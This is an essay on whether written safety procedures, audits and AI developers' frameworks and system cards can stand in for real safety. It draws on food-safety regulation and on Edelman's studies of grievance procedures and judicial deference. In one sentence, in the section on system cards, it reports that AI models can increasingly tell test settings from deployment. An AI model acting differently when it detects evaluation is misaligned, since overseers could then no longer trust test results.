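# Whether AI safety-process documentation can substitute for substantive safety in regulatory and judicial judgement

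## What does it mean for a document to stand in for safety?

Safety-process documentation consists of the policies, risk assessments, checklists, audit reports and incident procedures that an organisation writes as part of its safety work. Regulators and judges rely on these documents because they can seldom observe how likely an organisation is to cause harm. AI developers now produce many of them, partly by choice and partly because statutes in the European Union and California require it. How much an official can learn about a danger from such documents is an old question in industrial safety and employment law, and AI regulators now face it too.

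Two AI developers could have the same written incident procedure. If monitoring software flags a user who seems to want instructions for making a weapon, the on-call engineer must suspend the account within an hour and inform a manager. At one company, the alerts reach an engineer who has the authority to suspend accounts and has practised doing it. At the other, they go to a mailbox that nobody has opened since its owner left. A regulator who asked both companies for their procedure would receive the same document.

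A compliance artefact is a policy, checklist, audit report, certificate, risk assessment or incident procedure that an organisation can show as evidence that it meets a legal duty. Substantive safety is the absence, or acceptably low probability, of the harm that a rule is meant to prevent. Because safety is a matter of probability, neither a year without accidents nor a single accident proves how safe a company is. A document stands in for safety when an inspector or judge concludes that an organisation is safe, or careful enough, because the document exists.

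*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact but could not classify her or predict whether their paths would meet. A human driver was supposed to monitor the system and take over in that situation, but she was allegedly watching television on her phone. Any inventory of the car's safety measures would have listed the driver, even though that safeguard failed.

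Paperwork can also be worse than the safety behind it. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to write Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) plans. In these plans, a plant lists the hazards at each stage of processing, picks the points where it can control them, and sets a limit for each point. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, report that when the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, including 42 with incomplete hazard analyses. Yet the department's own sampling found *Salmonella* down by roughly 10 to 60 per cent on earlier levels, depending on the product. Anyone judging the industry by its documents alone would have missed this improvement. However, the 47 plants were under 1 per cent of those the department inspects, and a before-and-after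 comparison cannot separate the plans' effect from that of other changes.

### Why regulators look at process

Measuring harm and punishing it, the obvious alternative, hardly works for rare disasters. The US National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study that drew on pipeline and offshore oil regulation in four countries, describes rules against catastrophic failure as inherently difficult to assess because the failures are so few. Suppose that ten plants each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic explosion every year. The chance that none explodes in ten years is about 90 per cent. If every plant becomes ten times safer, that chance rises to 99 per cent. In both cases the regulator will most likely see a decade without an explosion. Data on near misses might help but, as the National Academies note, may not be available.

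Rules that require a safety management system therefore presume that steady attention to how an organisation handles risk should make disaster less likely, even though, according to the National Academies, the reduction "may not be provable empirically". That is a respectable reason to regulate process, but the same difficulty of proof means that accident statistics will rarely show when a process does nothing.

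Some harms are common but hard to see. Meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect microbes, and laboratory results may arrive after perishable food has left the plant. Motive is even harder to observe. Few managers write down that they rejected an applicant because of her race, so a court may treat the employer's policies and complaint procedures as indirect evidence of motive. Courts can then adopt employers' idea of compliance as the legal standard, a process the sociologist Lauren Edelman called legal endogeneity.

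Firms also know more than their regulators. The federal rule on hazardous chemical processes covered more than 25,000 facilities when Coglianese and Lazer wrote, from pharmaceutical makers to wastewater plants, and no agency could learn the weak points of each. Coglianese and Crum regard AI as a severe case of the same problem. Models differ in their design, training data and uses, and all of these change quickly. A fixed rule can fail to prevent the harm it targets. If a regulator bans racial variables from a model, the model may still learn to discriminate by using zip codes that correlate with race.

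### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer coined the term "management-based regulation" for rules that require a firm to plan for and manage its risks. They classify rules by whether the regulator steps in at the planning, action, or output stage of a firm's work. Technology-based rules apply to the action stage and prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules apply to the output stage, setting a result and letting the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules apply to the planning stage. To protect workers from a toxic solvent, for instance, a regulator could prescribe a particular extraction hood, cap the solvent's concentration in the air, or require each plant to study how its workers are exposed and write a plan to reduce that exposure.

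They argue that which type of rule makes sense depends on what the regulator can easily find out. If it can measure the harmful output, a performance standard lets firms look for the least costly way to meet it. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out one good method and require it. The theoretical case for management-based rules is strongest where the output is hard to measure and the firms are varied or fast-changing. The National Academies warn that people often call management-based rules performance-based because they leave firms so much freedom, although a firm can comply by having a management system, without showing any reduction in major accidents.

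Whether a plan leads to safer conduct depends on incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer set out in a small model. C is the cost of planning, and M is the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only after planning, so it decides whether to plan based on the expected value, E(M). Without a regulator, it plans if E(M) is greater than C and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive.

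A rule that requires only a plan can do some good when planning looks like a waste of money but would uncover profitable improvements. Massachusetts took this approach in its Toxics Use Reduction Act. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse that use and have a state-authorised planner certify a reduction plan, but they need not follow the plan. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging, but a facility could count towards that figure after carrying out only a few projects, and the firms were reporting on themselves.

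More often, Coglianese and Lazer think, neither planning nor following through is worth the cost to the firm. Their example is food safety. Investigators struggle to trace an illness to a particular plant, so the plant bears little of the cost of causing it. In such cases, requiring a firm to write a plan will produce little beyond the plan itself unless the regulator can judge the plan's quality and check that the firm carries it out.

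Enforcement can discourage firms from looking for hazards. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a hazard the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and a firm with a free choice would rather not plan. A firm that is required to plan has a motive to do it badly, or to leave out whatever an inspector is unlikely to notice. Regulators require planning in order to use the firm's superior knowledge of its own hazards, but that knowledge also lets the firm conceal them.

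The early record of food regulators suggests how much checking to expect. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year and usually examined a single product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork and left. At the Department of Agriculture, officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their districts. Both agencies came to accept documents in place of safety, without having set out to, because they lacked the staff or expertise to do more.

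The case for management-based rules still holds where the alternatives are worse. Coglianese and Crum recommend such rules for AI, noting that toxic pollution and foodborne illnesses fell after governments adopted them in other fields, but they concede that good results are "never guaranteed". They compare the approach to a dog's leash, which protects other people only while someone is holding it.

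### Four legal roles of a document

The law can make producing a safety document the duty itself, treat the document as evidence of care, let it support a presumption or a shield against liability, or accept it as a reason for lighter inspection or penalties. An official who relies on the document runs a different risk in each case.

Sometimes the law requires only that the document exist. Under the federal rule on hazardous chemicals, a firm must write operating procedures for normal and emergency conditions, certify them every year and audit its compliance every three years. A missing written procedure is itself a violation, so an inspector need not infer anything from it. If a document has replaced safety here, it did so when the rule-makers decided that written procedures would help reduce accidents. The Massachusetts act is the purest example. A firm that obtains its certified plan and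 then ignores it has complied, so any objection is to the statute itself.

A document plays a different role when it serves as evidence of care. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable precautions, and a written procedure is only one piece of evidence. The injured person can answer it with testimony about what employees actually did. The document may even hurt the company, since a procedure that everyone ignored suggests that managers knew of the danger. Substitution here is an error of reasoning in which the judge or jury treats the existence of the procedure as conclusive proof of care, without asking whether anyone followed it.

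A legislature can also draw the inference from documentation to safety in advance. Under a rebuttable presumption, a court treats a fact such as reasonable care as proved until the other side disproves it. A safe harbour goes further and shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. A presumption leaves the injured person free to show that a procedure did not work in practice, but the evidence will usually be in the company's own records. Under a safe harbour, such evidence may be irrelevant unless the statute makes a working procedure one of its conditions. The outcome then depends on how the legislature drafted those conditions, because the judge has little room to correct them.

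Documents can also earn a company less scrutiny. Coglianese and Lazer describe how an agency with few inspectors could assume that firms which avoid voluntary private audits carry more risk, and send its inspectors to those firms. This is sensible if the audits are honest, but an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient. The audit's mistakes are also hard to discover, because the report replaces the inspection that might have revealed them. An agency may also reduce a company's fine after a violation because the company had a compliance programme. If that programme existed only on paper, the public loses part of the penalty and the fine deters other companies less.

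### The documents that AI developers produce

AI developers have their own kinds of safety documents, most of them adapted from older industries. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. A framework usually centres on if-then commitments. For example, a developer may commit to tightening security and restricting access if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon. The framework is a plan, so a reader still has to find out whether the company followed it.

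A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at release. Its value depends on whether the tests resemble real use, which has become harder to ensure. Bengio and colleagues note that models can increasingly tell test settings from deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power developed the practice, but whether it suits general-purpose AI is still disputed.

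In a third-party audit, someone outside the company formally reviews a model, or the company's compliance with standards and its own policies. An incident report records a case in which the development or use of AI caused harm. It is the only artefact in the group that starts from something that went wrong, so it offers a check on the others. That check is still weak. Bengio and colleagues name the lack of incident reporting as one reason nobody can yet say how well current practices reduce risk. Their November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development of 20 organisations that had reported on their AI risk management. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

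## How does a compliance structure come to count as compliance?

Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity describes how, in American employment law, employers influenced the courts that judged them. This influence is missing from the usual view of regulation, in which a legislature writes a rule, firms obey or break it, and courts decide which they did.

The process begins with a statute that leaves its central term undefined. Employers respond by creating offices, policies and procedures that look lawful. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures from firm to firm and, in running them, turn a legal duty into a management task. When an employee sues, the employer's lawyer offers the structure as evidence of fair treatment. If the judge accepts it, other employers have a reason to build the same structure. Edelman (2016) traced this sequence in *Working Law*, which sets out her full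 theory after more than two decades of research.

### A vague duty and a visible answer

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's articles, points out that the act did not clearly define discrimination. Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to enforce Title VII, but until 1972 the commission could only negotiate with employers, not sue them. Employers therefore had an unclear legal duty, and they faced a public newly alert to unfair treatment.

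Edelman thought that employers who needed to look fair copied the model of fairness they knew best, the courts. A hypothetical electronics maker in 1966 has 2,000 non-union workers and an Air Force contract. Its foremen have always dismissed whomever they liked, and nobody at the company knows what would prove that those dismissals are free of racial bias. The company therefore writes a grievance procedure, although no law requires one. A dismissed worker may appeal to the head of the department and then to a vice-president, and each must reply in writing within ten days, much as a court has appeals and deadlines.

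*Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) traced when 52 employers in the San Francisco Bay Area adopted grievance procedures. The nonrandom sample, drawn from telephone directories, included 15 government agencies and 37 private firms, each with between 30 and more than 100,000 employees. Interviewers asked personnel directors for the history of each policy. A grievance procedure counted only if it was written and had at least two levels of review, so a manager's general promise of an open door did not qualify.

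None of the civil rights laws or guidelines required a grievance procedure for non-union staff, yet 34 of the 52 employers had one by 1983. Nine had adopted their first before the 1964 act, over more than a century. Seven more followed in the next decade, and another 16 between 1975 and 1983. (Two could not give a date.) Edelman cites a separate study by Westin and Feliu, which found that about a third of the companies with 100 or more employees in its sample had a formal complaint procedure in 1984, up from 10–15 per cent in 1979.

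The employers most exposed to the federal government adopted procedures fastest. Agencies, together with firms that earned at least a tenth of their income from federal contracts, did so at 2.3 times the rate of other private firms. The difference was concentrated in 1964–75, when political support for civil rights was strongest, which fits Edelman's claim that employers were responding to legal and public pressure. But the estimates for that period are based on only eight new procedures.

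Edelman also tested a rival explanation, that employers offered grievance procedures to keep unions out. Neither the share of workers in unions nor a failed attempt to form a union had a measurable effect on adoption, although several respondents said that employees with a way to complain were less likely to want a union. Respondents could say why the employer had created a procedure in only 22 cases, fewer than half. They mentioned legal worries, such as avoiding lawsuits, in 11 of those cases, fairness in 10 and morale in six. Edelman conceded that a wish to look legitimate is very hard to separate from a wish for efficiency or control. For example, large employers adopted procedures sooner, which might reflect their visibility to the public or the difficulty of managing many people.

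Edelman's next major study, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), extended the argument to a national survey of 346 organisations. It examined the structures employers built after 1964 as visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices. According to Talking About Organizations, employers had responded to the law in many different ways, and other organisations adopted the responses that succeeded in displaying effort.

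### How one firm's answer becomes normal practice

A few years later the San Jose company's personnel director moves to an insurer and sets up the same procedure there. Edelman's respondents described such moves, and some employers had hired a personnel expert because he had used up-to-date methods elsewhere. Magazines also spread the idea. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 1982, David Ewing told managers that the out-of-pocket costs of due process were "peanuts" and that lawyers thought an internal hearing could help a company in court. Once enough firms have a grievance procedure, not having one starts to look suspicious.

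If employers copy each other, adoption should speed up as procedures become common. Edelman tested this by comparing two models of the adoption rate, r, at time t. In the simpler model the rate depends only on the employer:

r(t) = exp(BX)

Here X stands for characteristics such as size, and B for the weight of each. The second model, known as a Gompertz model, adds a term for time:

r(t) = exp(BX) × exp(Ct)

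If C is greater than zero, the rate grows by the same proportion every year. The second model fitted the 1964–83 data far better (chi-squared improved by 38.7 with one degree of freedom, which would almost never happen by chance).

This is good evidence that adoption accelerated but weaker evidence that employers were copying each other, since a growing fear of lawsuits would produce the same curve. In 1980 and 1981 California's courts were making it easier for dismissed workers to sue, and every employer in the sample was in California. Another finding bears more directly on how the procedures spread. Employers that had created new personnel offices adopted grievance procedures faster in 1975–83, though not in earlier years, as one would expect if the people in those offices brought the idea with them.

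Professionals may also have added to employers' fear of lawsuits. In another article from 1992, Edelman, Steven Abraham and Howard Erlanger argued that personnel and legal journals had inflated the threat of wrongful-dismissal suits. Consultants and in-house lawyers have more work when managers are worried, but they may exaggerate without meaning to, because they hear about the alarming verdicts and seldom about the thousands of dismissals that nobody contests.

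### What happens to the duty inside the firm

Managerialization occurs when organisations carrying out legal duties recast them in terms of management goals. Articles in the *Harvard Business Review* recommended fair hearings because the hearings would make people better employees and stop rumours of unfair dismissals. These aims are respectable, but they differ from the aim of Title VII, and an employer can achieve them while discrimination continues.

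Suppose a Black technician at the San Jose company files a grievance because her supervisor keeps promoting white colleagues ahead of her. The personnel officer wants to settle the quarrel and keep production going, so he records a communication problem, arranges her transfer to another team and closes the file. The technician may even be content, but nobody has found out whether the supervisor discriminates, and the Black technicians still on his team are no better off. Edelman, Erlanger and John Lande described a similar pattern in 1993. The complaint handlers they interviewed tended to treat discrimination complaints as ordinary problems of management or personality.

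Decoupling, a gap between formal policy and daily practice, is a separate problem. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy and then keep them separate from the work. In the San Jose case, the personnel officer follows the procedure faithfully and still misses the discrimination. If foremen had warned their workers never to appeal, the procedure would have been decoupled from practice, no matter how well the personnel office understood the law.

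Edelman found a hint of decoupling when some personnel directors volunteered that employees rarely used their grievance procedures. She had no systematic data on this, and low use is hard to interpret because employees may fear retaliation, expect to lose, or have few grievances. A few years later, in a research grant summary, she still treated it as an open question whether such structures led employees to assert their legal rights.

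### Into court and back to the employer

The technician later loses her job and sues. The company's lawyer shows the judge the grievance procedure and the closed file. The judge cannot observe the supervisor's motives, but she can see that the company gave its workers a right of appeal, with deadlines and written decisions much like those of her own court. She concludes that the company treated the plaintiff fairly. A policy that an employer wrote to look lawful has now influenced what the law requires, and other lawyers can cite the decision. An agency can have the same effect if its investigators count a written procedure in an employer's favor or if the agency recommends one in its guidance.

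In 1990, Edelman wrote that courts had begun to treat grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment. Her example, *Cleary v. American Airlines* (1980), fits her point poorly because the airline's own dispute procedure helped the dismissed worker. The California court held that the procedure, together with his 18 years of service, obliged the airline to deal with him fairly, and it allowed his claim to proceed. A written procedure can therefore bind the firm that wrote it, and if courts had generally read procedures this way, employers might have been more hesitant to adopt them.

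*The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), by Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Erlanger, compared the advice in personnel journals with federal court decisions. Personnel professionals had promoted grievance procedures as protection against liability before courts generally gave employers that protection. Employers followed the advice, the procedures became common, and judges increasingly accepted them. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (both 1998), the Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies on offer. Having a complaint procedure helps to show reasonable care.

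Edelman and her co-authors called the grievance procedure a "rational myth", a belief about what works that people accept without much proof. Acting on the belief helped make it true. A personnel director who recommended a procedure in 1975 as protection against lawsuits was largely guessing, but by 1998 the same advice would have been legally sound. However, the belief that came true was about protecting employers in court, which a procedure could do whether or not it reduced discrimination. Edelman later had researchers code federal opinions to see how often judges checked whether it did.

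### Three conditions that favour the process

*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay on financial regulation from a symposium about *Working Law*, picks out three factors that contribute to legal endogeneity in Edelman's account: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries such as compliance officers and lawyers.

An ambiguous law leaves employers room to choose how to comply. If Title VII had required an appeal to an outside arbitrator, the San Jose company could not have met the requirement by offering an appeal to its own vice-president. A precise rule can still be bad, and firms can still break it, but they have less room to decide what it means.

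Without a clear measure of outcomes, it is hard to show that the chosen structure fails. Employment law required firms with 100 or more workers to report the race and sex of their workforce every year. But no particular share of Black managers proves or disproves discrimination, because employers differ in whom they can recruit and for what work. A judge therefore could not tell from these figures alone whether the grievance procedure worked. A regulator trying to prevent a rare catastrophe has even less outcome data.

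Intermediaries turn thousands of private choices into a standard. Personnel officers and lawyers led employers to respond to Title VII in similar ways, and told them what the courts had accepted. If every employer had designed its own response, judges would have seen no common practice to treat as normal.

The lack of an outcome measure probably matters most. If an inspector can measure the solvent in a factory's air, an elaborate policy will not protect a firm whose level is too high. When the harm is hard to measure, even a fairly precise rule can lead to arguments over paperwork.

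### Lobbying, capture and fraud

*Let's Talk* distinguishes two ways powerful financial firms influence the law. They can lobby before a statute passes, and they can shape its meaning afterwards by how they interpret and carry it out. The second kind of influence, called legal endogeneity, can happen even when the industry fought the statute and lost, provided that the winners left its main terms vague.

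Edelman's theory also differs from regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it should control, perhaps because its officials hope for jobs there. In the theory, a judge may have no connection with employers and still rely on grievance procedures, because they look like fair process to the judge and because both plaintiffs and defendants treat them as normal.

Nobody has to lie, either. At the San Jose company the procedure exists exactly as described, the personnel officer believes he solved a problem, and the lawyer gives the court a genuine document. This affects the choice of remedy, because penalties for false statements deter firms from inventing audits or backdating reports but do nothing about an accurate description of a procedure that does not work. To discover that it does not work, someone has to examine the procedure itself and what happened to the people who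 used it.

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec treated firms as more calculating in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She surveyed areas of American law, from environmental to securities law, in which a firm can reduce its liability by showing that it has an effective compliance programme. She found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct and argued that many are largely window dressing. A purely self-interested firm will adopt the cheapest programme that a court accepts, which explains the result without a theory of legitimacy or professional belief. A court can change such a firm's behaviour by refusing credit for weak programmes. If managers sincerely believe that their programmes work, as the other account suggests, someone also has to show them otherwise.

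In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described a related process that does not require an ambiguous statute or a court. As auditing spread through British public life, including hospitals and universities, auditors could rarely check the quality of medicine or teaching directly, so they checked whether the organisation had systems for controlling quality. Power thought this could fail in two ways. The paperwork may have nothing to do with the real work, which is called decoupling, or it may take over the work, as when a lecturer spends her time producing evidence of good teaching instead of preparing classes. Edelman's theory mostly concerns structures that change too little, whereas Power also worried about audits that change a great deal for the worse.

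Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to technology law. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that companies had handed their privacy duties to compliance staff, outside lawyers and vendors of compliance software, and that symbols of compliance were replacing actual protection of people's data. Privacy law clearly meets all three conditions. Its statutes use broad terms such as "reasonable" security, people may never learn that a company misused their data, and a large profession sells assessments and policies. Waldman described this shift as still under way, so his work is better evidence of how companies interpret privacy law than of how courts will eventually interpret it.

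### Objections to the theory

Contributors to the 2019 symposium asked when a symbolic structure might actually work. The theory allows for this, because a structure is symbolic if it signals attention to the law, and an effective complaint office does that too. Edelman's 1990 article describes how an office created for show might become useful. Its staff want to keep their jobs, and some come to believe in the ideals the office represents, so they may start to press for employees' rights from inside. Her early data cannot show how often this happens, because they record when employers adopted procedures, not whether anyone received fairer treatment.

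Another contributor argued that managerialization does not always harm workers. A manager who thinks that fair promotion helps her keep good engineers may pursue it more keenly than one who only fears a lawsuit. But the contributor also argued that market pressures and the law's own way of thinking about equality often turn managerialization against workers, and that these forces block reforms that would make judges less deferential to managers' versions of compliance.

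The symposium also raised the question of how power affects which symbols of compliance become standard. Edelman's comparison of union and non-union procedures suggests part of an answer. The non-union versions copied the multiple levels of review and the deadlines, but were less likely to let the employee bring counsel, give workers' representatives a say in the decision, or end with an impartial arbitrator. Employers apparently borrowed the features that looked like due process and left out those that could have overturned their decisions. A wish for legitimacy explains the borrowing, but the omissions are easier to explain by who had the power to write the procedure. The San Jose technician could not bargain for more protections as a union could.

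A related complaint is that people and politics nearly disappear from a process that seems to run by itself. The sociologist Robin Stryker recalls that she and Edelman wrote a handbook chapter, published in 2005, partly to reconcile their views. The chapter combined Edelman's account of how organisations mediate the law with Stryker's account of how legal and economic institutions shape each other through politics.

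The history of Title VII supports the combination. In 1964 Congress chose the vague wording and denied the commission the power to sue, then granted that power in 1972, and it could have decided differently each time. But most of the new grievance procedures in Edelman's sample appeared after 1975, when by her account political support for civil rights had begun to subside. Political pressure may have been necessary to start the process, but it seems professional advice and imitation could keep it going.

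## Do judges infer compliance from the structure alone?

In the San Jose example, the judge treated the company's grievance procedure as evidence of fairness without asking what it had done for the people who used it. Edelman's theory predicts that real judges reason this way, and do so more often as a structure becomes common. To test this, she and her colleagues read a random sample of federal court opinions and recorded what judges wrote about employers' policies and procedures.

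In these studies, "judicial deference" means that a judge uses a structure as evidence of compliance without really testing whether it is adequate. Lawyers usually use the phrase for a court's respect for the decision of an agency or a lower court. Adequacy scrutiny would mean checking whether the employer had designed and applied the structure in a way that could prevent the harm at issue.

### How the researchers coded the opinions

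Two studies draw on the same judicial opinions. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) asked how often and in what circumstances judges deferred. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) asked whether employers won more often when judges deferred.

The researchers searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions under five civil rights statutes, including Title VII and the 1967 act against age discrimination. They found 34,578 opinions from district (trial) courts and 16,604 from circuit (appeals) courts. They put these in date order and took every fiftieth, moving on to the next if an opinion did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim. This gave them 1,024 opinions from 1965 to 1999. They excluded Supreme Court decisions, because these were few and had influenced later decisions in the sample, and disability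 cases, because the employer's duty to accommodate the worker made deference hard to assess.

Law students with at least 100 hours of training read every opinion and looked for 45 types of structure. Some, such as grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, were direct responses to civil rights law. Others, such as staff handbooks and progressive discipline (warnings before dismissal), belonged to ordinary personnel management. The rest were business practices such as layoff plans and job tests.

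The opinions mentioned the ordinary practices most often. About 29 per cent mentioned a procedure for evaluating employees, 15 per cent a formal grievance procedure and only 4 per cent a simple policy against illegal conduct. The studies are therefore better evidence of how judges view orderly management in general than of how they view programmes that employers created to comply with civil rights law.

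The 2011 study measured reference, relevance and deference. A judge refers to a structure by mentioning it, for example by writing that an employee learned of her dismissal from the personnel office. The structure is relevant if the judge treats it as bearing on whether the employer discriminated, perhaps because the office reviewed the dismissal first. The judge defers by counting that review in the employer's favour without asking what the office looked at or whether it ever overruled a manager.

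### What deference looks like in an opinion

In the simplest cases, the judge never considers whether the structure worked. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), a trial court had found that a hospital dismissed a man because of his race. The Sixth Circuit overturned the finding, noting that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure to contest his dismissal, although the personnel director had told him that doing so would be "useless". The appeals court also did not question the hospital's claim that the dismissal was part of a workforce reduction, even though he was the only person to lose his job.

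Judges can also call a structure adequate while reciting facts that suggest the opposite. In *Lacy v. Ameritech*, an employer had rated its staff to decide whom to lay off. The plaintiff gave examples of white colleagues who had fared better under the supposedly neutral ratings. The employer had also retroactively changed the rating system and marked the plaintiff far too low on one of the criteria. The court dismissed all of this as irrelevant. To code such a case, a student coder must decide that the judge misread the evidence, so the researchers counted it only if two coders independently agreed. Excluding these cases barely changed the results.

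Finally, a judge may acknowledge that a structure is defective and rely on it anyway. The plaintiff in *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) accused her supervisor of harassment. Under her employer's policy, she was supposed to report harassment to that same supervisor, and the policy did not promise to protect her from retaliation. She testified that she and several co-workers had been too afraid to complain. The court ruled for the employer without a trial because "any reasonable policy will do", and an appeals court uphold the ruling in 2001. The case came just after the sample ended, so the figures do not include it.

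In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), by contrast, the judge examined the policy closely and ruled for the plaintiff. Her husband also worked at the company, which cited its rule against nepotism when it refused to promote her. The judge found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that nobody had mentioned the rule to her until she filed a complaint. The promotion would not have broken the rule as written.

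Employers can also win when a court examines whether they followed their own procedures. In *Schartz v. Unified School District No. 512* (1997), a teacher claimed that his school district had forced him out because of his age. The district replied that students had complained about his abusive language and that it had taken him through each step of its disciplinary policy. The court considered his objections to how the policy had been applied, found that the district had followed the steps properly, and ruled against him.

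Krieger and colleagues treated a structure as scrutinised if the judge analysed it even minimally, and they did not check whether the judge had reached the right answer. They therefore regard their figures for deference as a lower bound. But their definition may also overcount deference. An employee who alleges deliberate discrimination generally has to prove it. If her lawyer never challenges the grievance procedure, the judge has no evidence that it was a sham and little reason to discuss that question. An opinion that cites the procedure in the employer's favour will still count as deferring, although the real weakness may have been in the employee's case.

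### How often judges deferred, and who won

District court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In the circuit courts, the researchers found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30 per cent of opinions. They smoothed these figures over seven-year periods. The early part of the trend is uncertain because it depends on relatively few opinions, as the average opinion in the sample dates from 1990.

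Judges often failed to examine the structures they relied on. The average opinion contained 0.40 structures to which the judge deferred without examination, 0.22 that the judge examined and found adequate, and 0.20 examined and found inadequate, so judges skipped the examination for about half of these structures. Deference might still have become more common simply because employers had more structures to show a judge.

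Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal claim depended on something nobody could observe. The main example is a disparate-treatment claim, in which an employee says her employer treated her worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Such a claim depends on the employer's motive, so the result fits the theory well.

Krieger and colleagues used logistic regression to examine how deference related to who won. This method estimates how each feature of a case shifts the odds of an outcome when the other features stay the same. The outcome was at least a partial victory for the employee, which happened in 43 per cent of opinions. They controlled for factors including the type of court, the legal claims, the year, and the plaintiff's race, sex and occupation. Each structure to which the judge deferred had a coefficient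 of −1.10, and each structure that the judge examined and found adequate had a coefficient of −1.19. The two coefficients are statistically indistinguishable.

These coefficients are changes in the natural logarithm of the odds. Since exp(−1.10) is about 0.33, each instance of deference went with odds of winning about a third as high. For an employee who starts with the average 43 per cent chance, the calculation is:

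odds before = 0.43 / 0.57 ≈ 0.75

odds after = 0.75 × 0.33 ≈ 0.25

chance after = 0.25 / 1.25 ≈ 20 per cent

This figure is an illustration, not the researchers' own prediction, and the 43 per cent average already includes cases in which judges deferred. Given the statistical uncertainty in the coefficient, the result could be from about 16 to 26 per cent. The same calculation for a structure that the judge examined and approved gives 19 per cent. A policy that the judge did not examine was apparently associated with nearly the same advantage for the employer as one that the judge examined and approved.

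Deference did not guarantee that the employer won. An opinion might discuss several structures and find one inadequate. That finding had a coefficient of +4.23, which would raise the same employee's chance of winning from 43 per cent to about 98 per cent. An effect so large suggests that, in many of these cases, finding the structure inadequate was nearly the same as finding discrimination. In *McDowell*, for example, once the judge rejected the rule against nepotism, the company lost its explanation for refusing the promotion. It is therefore hard to treat what judges write about structures as a separate cause of how they rule.

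The link between deference and employer victories was stronger for liberal judges. The researchers scored each judge from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), based on the politics of the president and senators involved in the appointment. Each instance of deference was associated with an estimated drop in the employee's odds of winning of about 80 per cent for a judge at −0.5 and about 50 per cent for a judge at 0.5. Liberal judges favoured employees more than conservative judges did on average, but this difference disappeared as they deferred to more structures.

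Krieger and colleagues suggest that the trappings of due process may impress liberal judges more. Alternatively, a liberal judge who reluctantly decides for an employer may feel more need to point to the employer's procedures. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the main result. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance when the lip-service cases are left out, and it also misses the threshold in a smaller set of cases that the researchers examined separately.

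### Does the structure sway the judge?

A judge may have decided that the employee's evidence was too weak, and then mentioned the grievance procedure to make the opinion more convincing. Deference would then be correlated with employer victories without causing them. Krieger and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from written opinions whether the decision or the deference came first, but they offer several reasons to doubt that judges were only justifying decisions they had already made.

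Taking account of the judges' politics did not weaken the link, as it should have if conservative judges were citing policies as an excuse to rule against employees. The researchers then compared opinions by the same judge, which they could do because 198 of the 670 judges had written more than one opinion in the sample. The coefficient moved slightly, from −1.10 to −1.17. This is good evidence against the idea that the link arises because some judges both like policies and favour employers. But one judge's cases still differ, and she may defer in those where the employee had less evidence.

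Their other check used the rules on summary judgment, in which a party asks the court to decide a case without a trial. When an employer asks for this, the judge must draw any reasonable inference in the employee's favour, so the judge may not infer from a policy that the employer had no discriminatory motive. The researchers reasoned that a district judge, who risks reversal on appeal, was unlikely to break this rule on purpose, so if deference were deliberate, it should be rare in these opinions or unrelated to who won. Among 450 opinions on employers' requests for summary judgment in disparate-treatment cases, the coefficient was −1.18, much the same as before.

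This suggests that many judges did not notice they were making an inference, but it does not show that the inference changed the result. A judge who thinks a claim is hopeless may mention the employer's fair procedures without believing that they affect the outcome. Neither check measures how strong the employee's evidence was, and the only description of that evidence comes from the judge whose reasoning is in question.

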